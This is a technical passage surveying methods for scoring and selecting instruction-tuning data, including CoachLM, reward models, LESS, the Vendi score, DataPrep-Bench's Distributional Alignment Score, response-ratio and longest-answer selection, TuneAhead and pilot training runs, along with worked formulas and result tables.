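In *CoachLM*, a Huawei project, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried to repair Alpaca instead of filtering it. After setting aside unsuitable pairs, language experts checked about 4,900 and revised 2,301 of them (47%). The work took 129 person-days. The team then trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the most heavily revised pairs and had it rewrite the rest of the dataset.

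| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that ChatGPT rated above 4.5 | 17.7% | 78.9% |
| ChatGPT's average rating, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.31 |
| Average length of an answer (words) | 43.9 | 143.1 |
| Experts' average rating of 150 answers, out of 100 | 71.2 | 75.0 |

The share of highly rated pairs more than quadrupled, but the experts saw only a modest improvement. The threshold explains part of the difference, because a small increase can lift a pair from 4.0 to above 4.5. The answers had also become three times as long, and language models used as raters often favour longer answers. One expert described a case in which CoachLM expanded on an invented fact instead of correcting it. Even so, experts rated the answers of a model trained on the revised data 64.3 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for one trained on the original data.

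Raters can have other biases, such as favoring answers in their own style or, when they see several answers together, answers in a particular position in the list. They also cannot reliably check solutions to problems they cannot solve. For example, such a rater may well give a 5 to a polished two-page solution to a competition problem that divides by zero halfway through, and mark a correct three-line solution down to a 4 for lack of detail.

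### Reward-model scores

A reward model produces a number for any pair of prompt and answer, so a builder can use it as a rater without writing a rating prompt. This assumes that answers people prefer are also good for training. The model processes each example once and generates no text, so it should need less compute than a large assistant.

Superfiltering reports that scoring Alpaca with a reward model published by OpenAssistant took 1,400 minutes. That is 1.6 seconds per example, which is slow for a model that reads each example only once, so the figure probably reflects the software more than the method. Selecting 5%, 10% or 15% of the data with the reward model also gave worse results than using Superfiltering's own method.

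These scores may not be comparable across prompts. Developers usually train a reward model, as in OpenAssistant's case, on the difference r(better) − r(worse) between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would change neither the differences nor the loss. Training therefore never forces scores for different prompts onto a common scale, but sorting a dataset by score treats them as if they shared one.

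Suppose answers to a tax question get quality scores between −2 and 1, while birthday poems get scores between 1 and 4. A dataset builder who keeps everything above 1.5 would keep a mediocre poem that scores 2 and discard even the best possible tax answer. The scores are safer for choosing among several answers to the same prompt, which is how Magpie-style datasets and reinforcement learning can use them.

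### Gradient influence

LESS starts from a target, such as a few questions of the kind the model should get better at, and estimates how much each training example would help. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. If ordinary gradient descent takes one step on a training example z, with learning rate η, the loss on a target example z′ changes by approximately

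−η ∇loss(z′) · ∇loss(z).

The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. In a model with two weights, let the target's gradient be (1, 2). A training example with gradient (2, 1) gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so with η = 0.01 a step on it should lower the target's loss by 0.04. An example with gradient (−2, 1) gives zero and shouldn't help.

Xia and colleagues made two changes for instruction tuning. Gradients tend to be smaller for long answers, because each is an average over many tokens, so the plain formula favours short answers. They therefore compare only directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two. They also replace the training example's gradient with Γ, the step that Adam would take. Adam is the usual method for training language models, and its steps depend on running averages of earlier gradients. The full score adds up the results at several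 checkpoints θᵢ:

influence(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇loss(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ)).

This is why LESS needs a short warm-up run. The formula requires checkpoints from training and Adam's running averages, but the builder hasn't trained on the selected data yet, and cannot select it without the formula. To break the circle, the researchers train the model on a random 5% of the data for four passes, updating only a small set of added weights, and save a checkpoint after each pass. Without the warm-up, the selected data produced an average of 46.2 on three tests, hardly better than the 46.0 from random data. With it, the average was 49.3. (The version without warm-up also had to use the plain gradient, so the comparison changes two things at once.)

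They then compressed every gradient to 8,192 numbers and selected the 5% of about 270,000 examples that best matched the target. TydiQA contains questions in nine languages, and BBH consists of hard reasoning tasks.

| | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, all data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B, random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
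| Mistral 7B, LESS 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B, all data | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

The data LESS selected always beat random data, and beat the full dataset in four of the six cases. LESS could also match examples by task instead of wording. For a Bengali question about a passage, it chose an English example of the same kind of question, while simpler methods chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks.

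Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, not counting the warm-up. A builder can reuse the stored gradients for new targets in under a minute, and data selected with one model also works for others. But the score is always relative to a target, so it can't be used to judge whether a dataset is good for a general assistant unless a few examples can represent all of that assistant's work.

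If a helpful example occurs 100 times in the dataset, this score is equally high for every copy, although the model learns little from the last 99. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a lower loss on the target does not always mean better answers.

Later work tries to correct how LESS selects data. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) builds on the same influence calculation but aims for data that serves several abilities at once. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats the influence scores as a table of similarities between target and training examples. Researchers can apply different selection rules to this table, so they can test how to compare examples separately from how to choose among them.

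### Diversity of the whole set

A score for single examples cannot detect repetition, so some measures apply to the whole dataset. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts the effective number of species, which ecologists use to express the diversity of a population. The score estimates how many completely different examples would be as diverse as the dataset.

The calculation begins with a table K that gives the similarity of every pair of examples, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n examples, let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is then

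Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

with 0 log 0 counted as 0. Take three examples, of which the first two are identical and the third has nothing in common with them:

K =
| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The sum in the formula is 0.637, so the score is exp(0.637) ≈ 1.89. Three identical examples would score 1, and three entirely different ones would score 3. Without the duplicate, the remaining two examples would score 2, so adding the copy slightly lowers the diversity score by making the set less even.

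A simpler measure is the average dissimilarity between all pairs of examples, but it changes little as an already varied dataset becomes more varied. If a dataset goes from ten equally common, completely different kinds of example to twenty, the average rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

Finding the eigenvalues of the full table for n examples takes time proportional to n³, which is impractical for large datasets. If each example has an embedding of d numbers, a shortcut takes time proportional to d²n instead. For Alpaca's 52,002 examples and embeddings of 384 numbers, that is about 18,000 times less work. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the score in a family of measures that mostly count an effective number of distinct elements or groups.

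The score depends on what the builder counts as similar, and Liang and colleagues use versions with two different embedding models. It also doesn't measure whether the examples are good. Shuffling a dataset so that every question had another question's answer would ruin it for training, but every text would still be there, and the pairs might even look more varied. Friedman and Dieng advise using their score alongside a measure of quality.

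Diversity alone didn't help much in Superfiltering's tests either. A 5% subset of Alpaca chosen to cover many clusters of examples did no better than a random one. But in Deita's tests, which kept average complexity and quality close to those of the pool, a similarity filter raised MT-Bench scores from 5.82 to 6.17 in the stronger pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 in the weaker one.

### Using an example as a prompt

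URIAL showed that a base model can pick up much of an assistant's behaviour from three examples in its prompt. A builder can use the same effect to test a training example by putting it before some test questions and measuring whether the model answers them better. Li and colleagues mention a 2023 one-shot method of this kind, which they note needs a separate test set. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* also bases data selection on what a model learns from its prompt.

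With m test questions qⱼ and their known answers aⱼ, a simple version of the score for an example z is the share of questions on which it lowers the loss:

score(z) = (number of questions with loss(aⱼ | z, qⱼ) < loss(aⱼ | qⱼ)) / m.

If an example lowers the loss on 60 of 100 questions, its score is 0.6. No weights change, so there is no training run, but scoring Alpaca with 100 test questions takes about 5.2 million passes, compared with 104,000 for IFD.

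The method assumes that whatever helps as a prompt would also help as training data. An example can help as a prompt by showing the right format, even if its content is wrong. If the test questions are multiple-choice, for instance, an example that answers with a single letter shows the model how to respond. Conversely, an accurate explanation of Swedish inheritance law would probably help with none of the 100 questions, so it would score near zero even if the finished assistant needed that knowledge.

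## How well the scores predict training results

A quality score is useful only if data that scores higher trains better models. Developers have mostly checked this within single datasets, but someone building a chat assistant often has to choose among several datasets.

### Eighteen scores on whole datasets

DataPrep-Bench, which Liang and colleagues released in July 2026, tests 18 scores on whole datasets across general knowledge, mathematics, science, medicine, finance and law. For each domain, they collected a pool of public instruction datasets, 14 for general knowledge and between 8 and 10 for the others. The mathematics pool, for example, has three mathematics datasets and seven general ones, including UltraChat and Tülu 3's instruction data. They mixed the two kinds because datasets that all suited the domain would have led to very similar results, making the correlations unstable.

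They trained Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these datasets and tested the resulting models in each domain. For each score, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between the value q that a dataset received and the result s after training on it:

r = Σ(qᵢ − q̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A correlation of 1 means that results rise in a straight line with the score, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that they fall in a straight line as the score rises. Scores that apply to single examples are averaged over the dataset. The table shows ten of the 18 scores. It gives the average correlation over the three base models, without its sign, and the average time needed to score a dataset.

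| Score | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Alignment Score (DAS) | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 306 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 110 |
| QuRating, expertise required | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 85 |
| FineWeb-Edu, educational value | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 12 |
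| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 41 |
| Vendi score (SimCSE embeddings) | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 459 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Deita, quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 435 |
| Deita, complexity | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 344 |
| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 40 |

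DAS, Liang and colleagues' own score, was the only one above 0.70 in all three of mathematics, science and medicine. QuRating's expertise rating came close in size and took less than a third as long as DAS. But Liang and colleagues count medicine, where the figure was 0.65, among the expertise rating's failures, which would mean that datasets with higher ratings trained worse medical models.

They also describe finance and law as hard for every score. That is true of most scores, including DAS, but Superfiltering reached 0.67 in finance, about as high as DAS reached in general knowledge. Superfiltering was nearly useless in science, so a builder could not have known in advance that it would work in finance.

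Many scores also changed sign between settings, and selecting data by a score with the wrong sign means choosing the worse data. In law, the correlations for Deita's quality score had magnitudes of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24 for the three base models, but they average only 0.04 because Llama's has the opposite sign to the other two. DAS changed sign in finance.

With so few datasets, even large correlations are uncertain. In a pool of eight datasets, r must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation of 0.73 between DAS and Qwen's results in medicine is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.95. The full comparison also contains 324 correlations (18 scores, six domains and three models), so about 16 would look significant by chance even if no score predicted anything.

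### How the Distributional Alignment Score works

DAS measures how closely a dataset resembles the text a builder wants the model to handle. The builder supplies a proxy, a trusted dataset from the target domain. For medicine, Liang and colleagues used ReasonMed. They didn't use the test questions, because choosing training data by its similarity to a test would make the test results unreliable.

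They take 5,000 random examples from each dataset and turn each example into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The similarity of two embeddings x and y is

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 1,

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each dataset to the average similarity between them. If a and a′ are examples from the candidate dataset, and b and b′ are examples from the proxy, then

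MMD² = mean κ(a, a′) + mean κ(b, b′) − 2 × mean κ(a, b)

DAS = −MMD.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 within the candidate, 0.80 within the proxy and 0.60 between the two. MMD² is then 0.70 + 0.80 − 1.20 = 0.30, and DAS is −√0.30 ≈ −0.55. If the similarity between the two were 0.74, MMD² would be 0.02 and DAS would rise to −0.14. A candidate whose embeddings match the proxy's exactly gets the highest possible score, 0.

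Liang and colleagues motivate the score with a theorem about models trained on one kind of data and applied to another. In the theorem, the error on the target data is at most the sum of the error on the training data, the MMD between the two, and some further terms. This is only an upper limit, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove a closer dataset will train a better assistant.

DAS also barely depends on whether answers are correct. Changing the final number in every solution of a mathematics dataset would hardly alter the embeddings, so the incorrect dataset would score about as well as the original. DAS measures relevance, and it worked well because relevance varied so much within the pools.

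### Recognising the subject

A score can do well in this kind of test just by reflecting a dataset's subject. Suppose training on three mathematics datasets gives results of 40, 44 and 48 on a mathematics test, and training on seven general ones gives 18, 20, 20, 22, 22, 24 and 28. A score of 1 for every mathematics dataset and 0 for every general one has a correlation of 0.96 with these results. But it would not help a builder choose among the three mathematics datasets, which is the more realistic problem.

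In medicine, finance and law, only one of the eight datasets in each pool comes from the domain. Liang and colleagues partly blame this imbalance for the weak results in finance and law. They also suggest that general-purpose embeddings miss the conventions of these professions. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because DAS reached 0.77 in medicine with the same split. The choice of proxy may matter too, since the law proxy, DISC-Law-SFT, covers Chinese law, while both law tests are in English.

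Liang and colleagues designed the test and the winning score and chose the proxies, so an independent test with other datasets would be valuable. They left out gradient methods such as LESS because these take a lot of computation and need a known target. DAS also needs a target, which the proxy provides, but it is hard to say what the proxy should be for a general assistant. DAS's correlation of 0.68 in general knowledge comes from a single set of exam questions, MMLU-Redux, so it is little evidence of how well DAS predicts performance on open-ended requests.

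### Answer length compared with prompt length

Scores have an easier job within one dataset, where the examples have more in common. In an October study, *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared four simple measures of an example:

- length, the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together
- response ratio, the number of answer tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens
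- semantic density, the average rarity of the answer's words
- alignment, the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer

For each measure, they sorted the examples and split them into low, middle and high groups with about equal numbers of tokens. They trained Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each group, using 10% samples of two collections of language tasks, Natural Instructions and FLAN. With four measures, three groups, two models and two datasets, there were 48 runs. During training, they measured perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the models' answers to 100 held-out tasks.

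Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. The group with high response ratios reached clearly lower perplexity than the other groups and ranked near the top of the judge's scores with both models and both datasets. But the judge's scores overlapped heavily between groups, so most of the evidence comes from perplexity, which is a weak basis for judging an assistant because LIMA reported that perplexity got worse while answers improved.

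Alignment predicted training results well on Natural Instructions but not on FLAN, where the middle-alignment group did best. This may be because examples with high response ratios were concentrated in different groups. The high-alignment group contained 48.7% of them on Natural Instructions but only 20.0% on FLAN, where 49.2% were in the middle group.

To separate the two measures, Necula and colleagues did 24 more training runs. They first removed the examples with high response ratios and sorted the rest by alignment again. When Qwen was trained on FLAN, the middle group lost its advantage. When they instead removed the high-alignment examples and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results hardly changed. This suggests that response ratio predicts training results independently of alignment, whereas alignment's success depended partly on response ratio.

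The amount of answer text may explain this result. The groups contain equal numbers of tokens, but that count includes prompts, and the model learns mainly from the answers. In FLAN's high group, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two groups, the medians are 113.5 and 3. Judging by these medians, answers make up about 36% of the high group's tokens and less than 3% of the others', so the high group has roughly 14 times as much answer text. Necula and colleagues also attribute the result to dense answers. Training on equal numbers of answer tokens would show whether anything else contributes.

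All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences could be due to chance. Many of the examples also have one-word answers, which are rare in modern instruction data. Some of FLAN's examples with a high response ratio ask for a whole news article based on a few highlights, while the low-ratio versions ask for the highlights of a given article. Filtering an assistant's data to keep only the high-ratio versions would train the model to invent details and give it little practice at summarising.

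### The thousand longest answers

Choosing the examples with the longest answers is an even simpler rule, and it had already done surprisingly well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used it to pick 1,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. GPT-4 compared this model with versions trained on other data, using 1,030 prompts from five test sets.

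| Data used for the other model | Longest answers better (%) | Tie (%) | Other better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| The 1,000 Alpaca examples ChatGPT rated highest | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 |

ChatGPT had rated most of the 1,000 longest examples only 3.5, so AlpaGasus, with its threshold of 4.5, would have discarded them. Yet the model trained on the longest examples was preferred to the one trained on the examples selected by ChatGPT's ratings.

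GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so Zhao and colleagues also forced the rival models to write at least 150 tokens. The model trained on the longest answers still beat the one trained on the answers ChatGPT scored highest, by 57.0% to 23.0%. Human judges who were told to ignore length preferred the longest-answer model to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgements.

But choosing the longest answers did not always work best. LIMA's examples were better for the larger Llama 2 13B, by 44.3% to 36.2%. On MT-Bench, Mistral 7B scored 5.80 when trained on the longest answers, 6.06 on those ChatGPT rated highest and 6.18 on LIMA. Length's advantage over ChatGPT's ratings was also smaller on Evol-Instruct, a dataset with better answers than Alpaca's, and disappeared on one test. Length probably worked so well on Alpaca because many of its answers are short and poor.

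### Selecting data against picking it at random

A score is worth computing only if training on the examples it selects gives better results than training on a random subset of the same size. Beating the whole dataset isn't enough, because a random subset might do that too. In Deita's experiments, which kept 6,000 examples out of 100,000 or more, several scores did not beat random selection.

Selection has less to offer when a builder keeps a large share of the data. Suppose that scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. If the builder keeps the top share f, the average usefulness of the selected examples exceeds that of a random selection by

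gain = r × φ(z) / f

standard deviations, where z is the cut-off on the bell curve and φ(z) is the curve's height there. For a score with r = 0.3, the gains are:

| Share kept | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.10 |

A score that appears to work well for selecting a few thousand examples may therefore add little to a dataset of a million. The actual gains could be even smaller, because the formula doesn't account for the variety lost when selecting by score yields many similar examples.

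Djuhera and colleagues encountered that problem when they rated Tülu 3's instruction data and SmolTalk, which together have about two million examples. They had Llama 3.3 70B label each example's task type and rate its request and answer. It rated more than 80% of the requests in both datasets good or excellent, so there was little obviously poor data to remove. They drew a representative sample of 100,000 examples from each dataset, then combined the highest-rated examples from both samples into a mixture of 80,000. The table gives average scores over 14 tests.

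| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, sample of 100,000 | 48.07 | 33.73 |
| SmolTalk, sample of 100,000 | 48.88 | 34.32 |
| Highest-rated 80,000 from both samples | 48.33 | 33.93 |
| The same, plus 3,000 from neglected tasks | 48.55 | 34.19 |
| Tülu 3, all | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk, all | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| TuluTalk (808,000 from both) | 51.62 | 35.89 |

Training on the highest-rated examples gave worse results than training on an unfiltered sample of SmolTalk. The filter had changed the balance of tasks. Requests for information fell to 12% of the mixture, compared with 20% of SmolTalk and 25% of Tülu 3. Adding 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from underrepresented tasks recovered some of the loss.

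When Djuhera and colleagues applied the adjusted recipe to the full datasets, the resulting mixture, TuluTalk, slightly outperformed both sources, and it did so on three other base models too. TuluTalk has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. But the improvement may not come from the ratings. Tülu 3 consists almost entirely of single exchanges, mostly about mathematics, programming and facts, while 70% of SmolTalk is longer conversations, so combining them could help even without a filter. The main comparison doesn't include a random sample of the same size from the two datasets, which would show how much the ratings added.

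### Why a score can work within a dataset but fail between datasets

Examples from the same dataset usually share a format and style, and often a teacher model, so a difference in their scores is likely to reflect their content. Format, style and teacher model all change between datasets, and any of them can affect the score more than an example's usefulness does.

Take an invented score for two datasets and the usefulness of their examples for teaching mathematics:

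| | Scores of three examples | Usefulness | Average score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics solutions | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Long, friendly chats | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 3 |

Within each dataset, the score ranks the examples perfectly. But the chats have a much higher average score, so a builder who compared averages would choose the wrong dataset. This could easily happen with ratings that reward detail.

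An average score also doesn't show how repetitive or how large a dataset is, even though a varied dataset of 500,000 examples may teach a model more than 500 slightly better ones.

Whether a dataset helps or harms can also depend on the base model. In another part of DataPrep-Bench, Liang and colleagues generated training examples from the same textbooks with twelve methods, most of which used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained models on each resulting dataset together with Dolly and compared the results with training on Dolly alone. In finance, all twelve datasets improved Llama 3.1 8B, but ten of them made Qwen2.5 7B worse. A score that depends only on the data is the same for both models, so it can't predict that a dataset will improve one and make the other worse.

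Some of the data the method produced also looked fine but made a model worse. Llama scored 67.1 on MMLU-Redux when trained on Dolly alone, but between 47.4 and 52.9 when any of the twelve general-knowledge datasets was added. Liang and colleagues point out that scores based on the surface of the text would not have detected this drop.

### Predicting the result from a short training run

A short training run measures how the data and the model interact, which a score based on text alone cannot do. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, June 2026) uses a 100-step run to predict the result of full training. It combines ten measurements from the run, such as how steadily the loss falls and how much the gradients vary, with 14 properties of the dataset, including its size, perplexity and share of near-duplicates. A predictor made of decision trees, trained on past training runs, estimates the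 final MMLU score from these 24 numbers.

The researchers completed more than 1,300 runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, varying the data and the training settings, and held back 370 to test the predictor. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| What the prediction uses | Error |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the dataset | 6.58 |
| 14 properties of the dataset | 3.50 |
| 10 measurements from the short run | 3.38 |
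| Results of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| Dataset properties and short run together | 1.47 |

The combined predictor was within three points of the true result for 95.1% of the runs. Luo and colleagues also tested it as a filter that launches full training only if the predicted score is at least 55%. It would have launched 36.1% of the runs, saved 58.4% of the computing and kept 94.5% of the runs whose true score met the threshold.

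Much of this success comes from recognising runs that damage the model. More than half of the held-out runs ended below 50% on MMLU. One run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and rose to 48.7% after the researchers lowered the learning rate and removed duplicates and outliers. Spotting such failures saves money, but an error of 1.47 points is too large for choosing between two good datasets. For example, the full Tülu 3 and SmolTalk datasets differ by about one point on Llama 3.1 8B.

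The predictor also needs many earlier training runs. With 400 runs on Llama 3 8B, its error was 5.02 points, and Luo and colleagues say that a substantially different base model may need new calibration runs. They tested only LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights, so the 100-step limit may not suit other kinds of training.

### When to run a pilot instead

A group without hundreds of past runs can train its base model on a sample of each candidate dataset and test the results. When Djuhera and colleagues did this with 10% samples, SmolTalk's sample beat Tülu 3's on both base models, and the full datasets finished in the same order. But SmolTalk's sample also beat the small version of TuluTalk, whereas the full TuluTalk beat SmolTalk. A pilot of this size therefore can't reliably rank datasets that differ by a few tenths of a point. Repeating it with several random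 seeds would at least show how much the results vary by chance.

A pilot makes most sense when only a few candidates are left. If they are similar in size, testing three at 10% takes about a third of the compute of a full training run, but testing fifty takes as much as five full runs. With a long list, a builder can first discard the worst candidates using quick scores and the duplicate and licence checks. Slow ratings are harder to justify, because they can take longer than a training run.

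A pilot is also more useful when the candidate datasets cover different subjects, the base model is new, or there is no known good proxy for the target, because scores are most likely to mislead in these cases. The pilot should use tests that resemble the assistant's real work.

Pilots can also fail to detect repetition in a dataset. A sample of 5,000 examples from a very repetitive dataset may train a model as well as 5,000 from a varied one, even though training on the rest of the repetitive dataset would not improve the model further. Training on two sample sizes, such as 5,000 and 20,000, would show whether the results are still improving.
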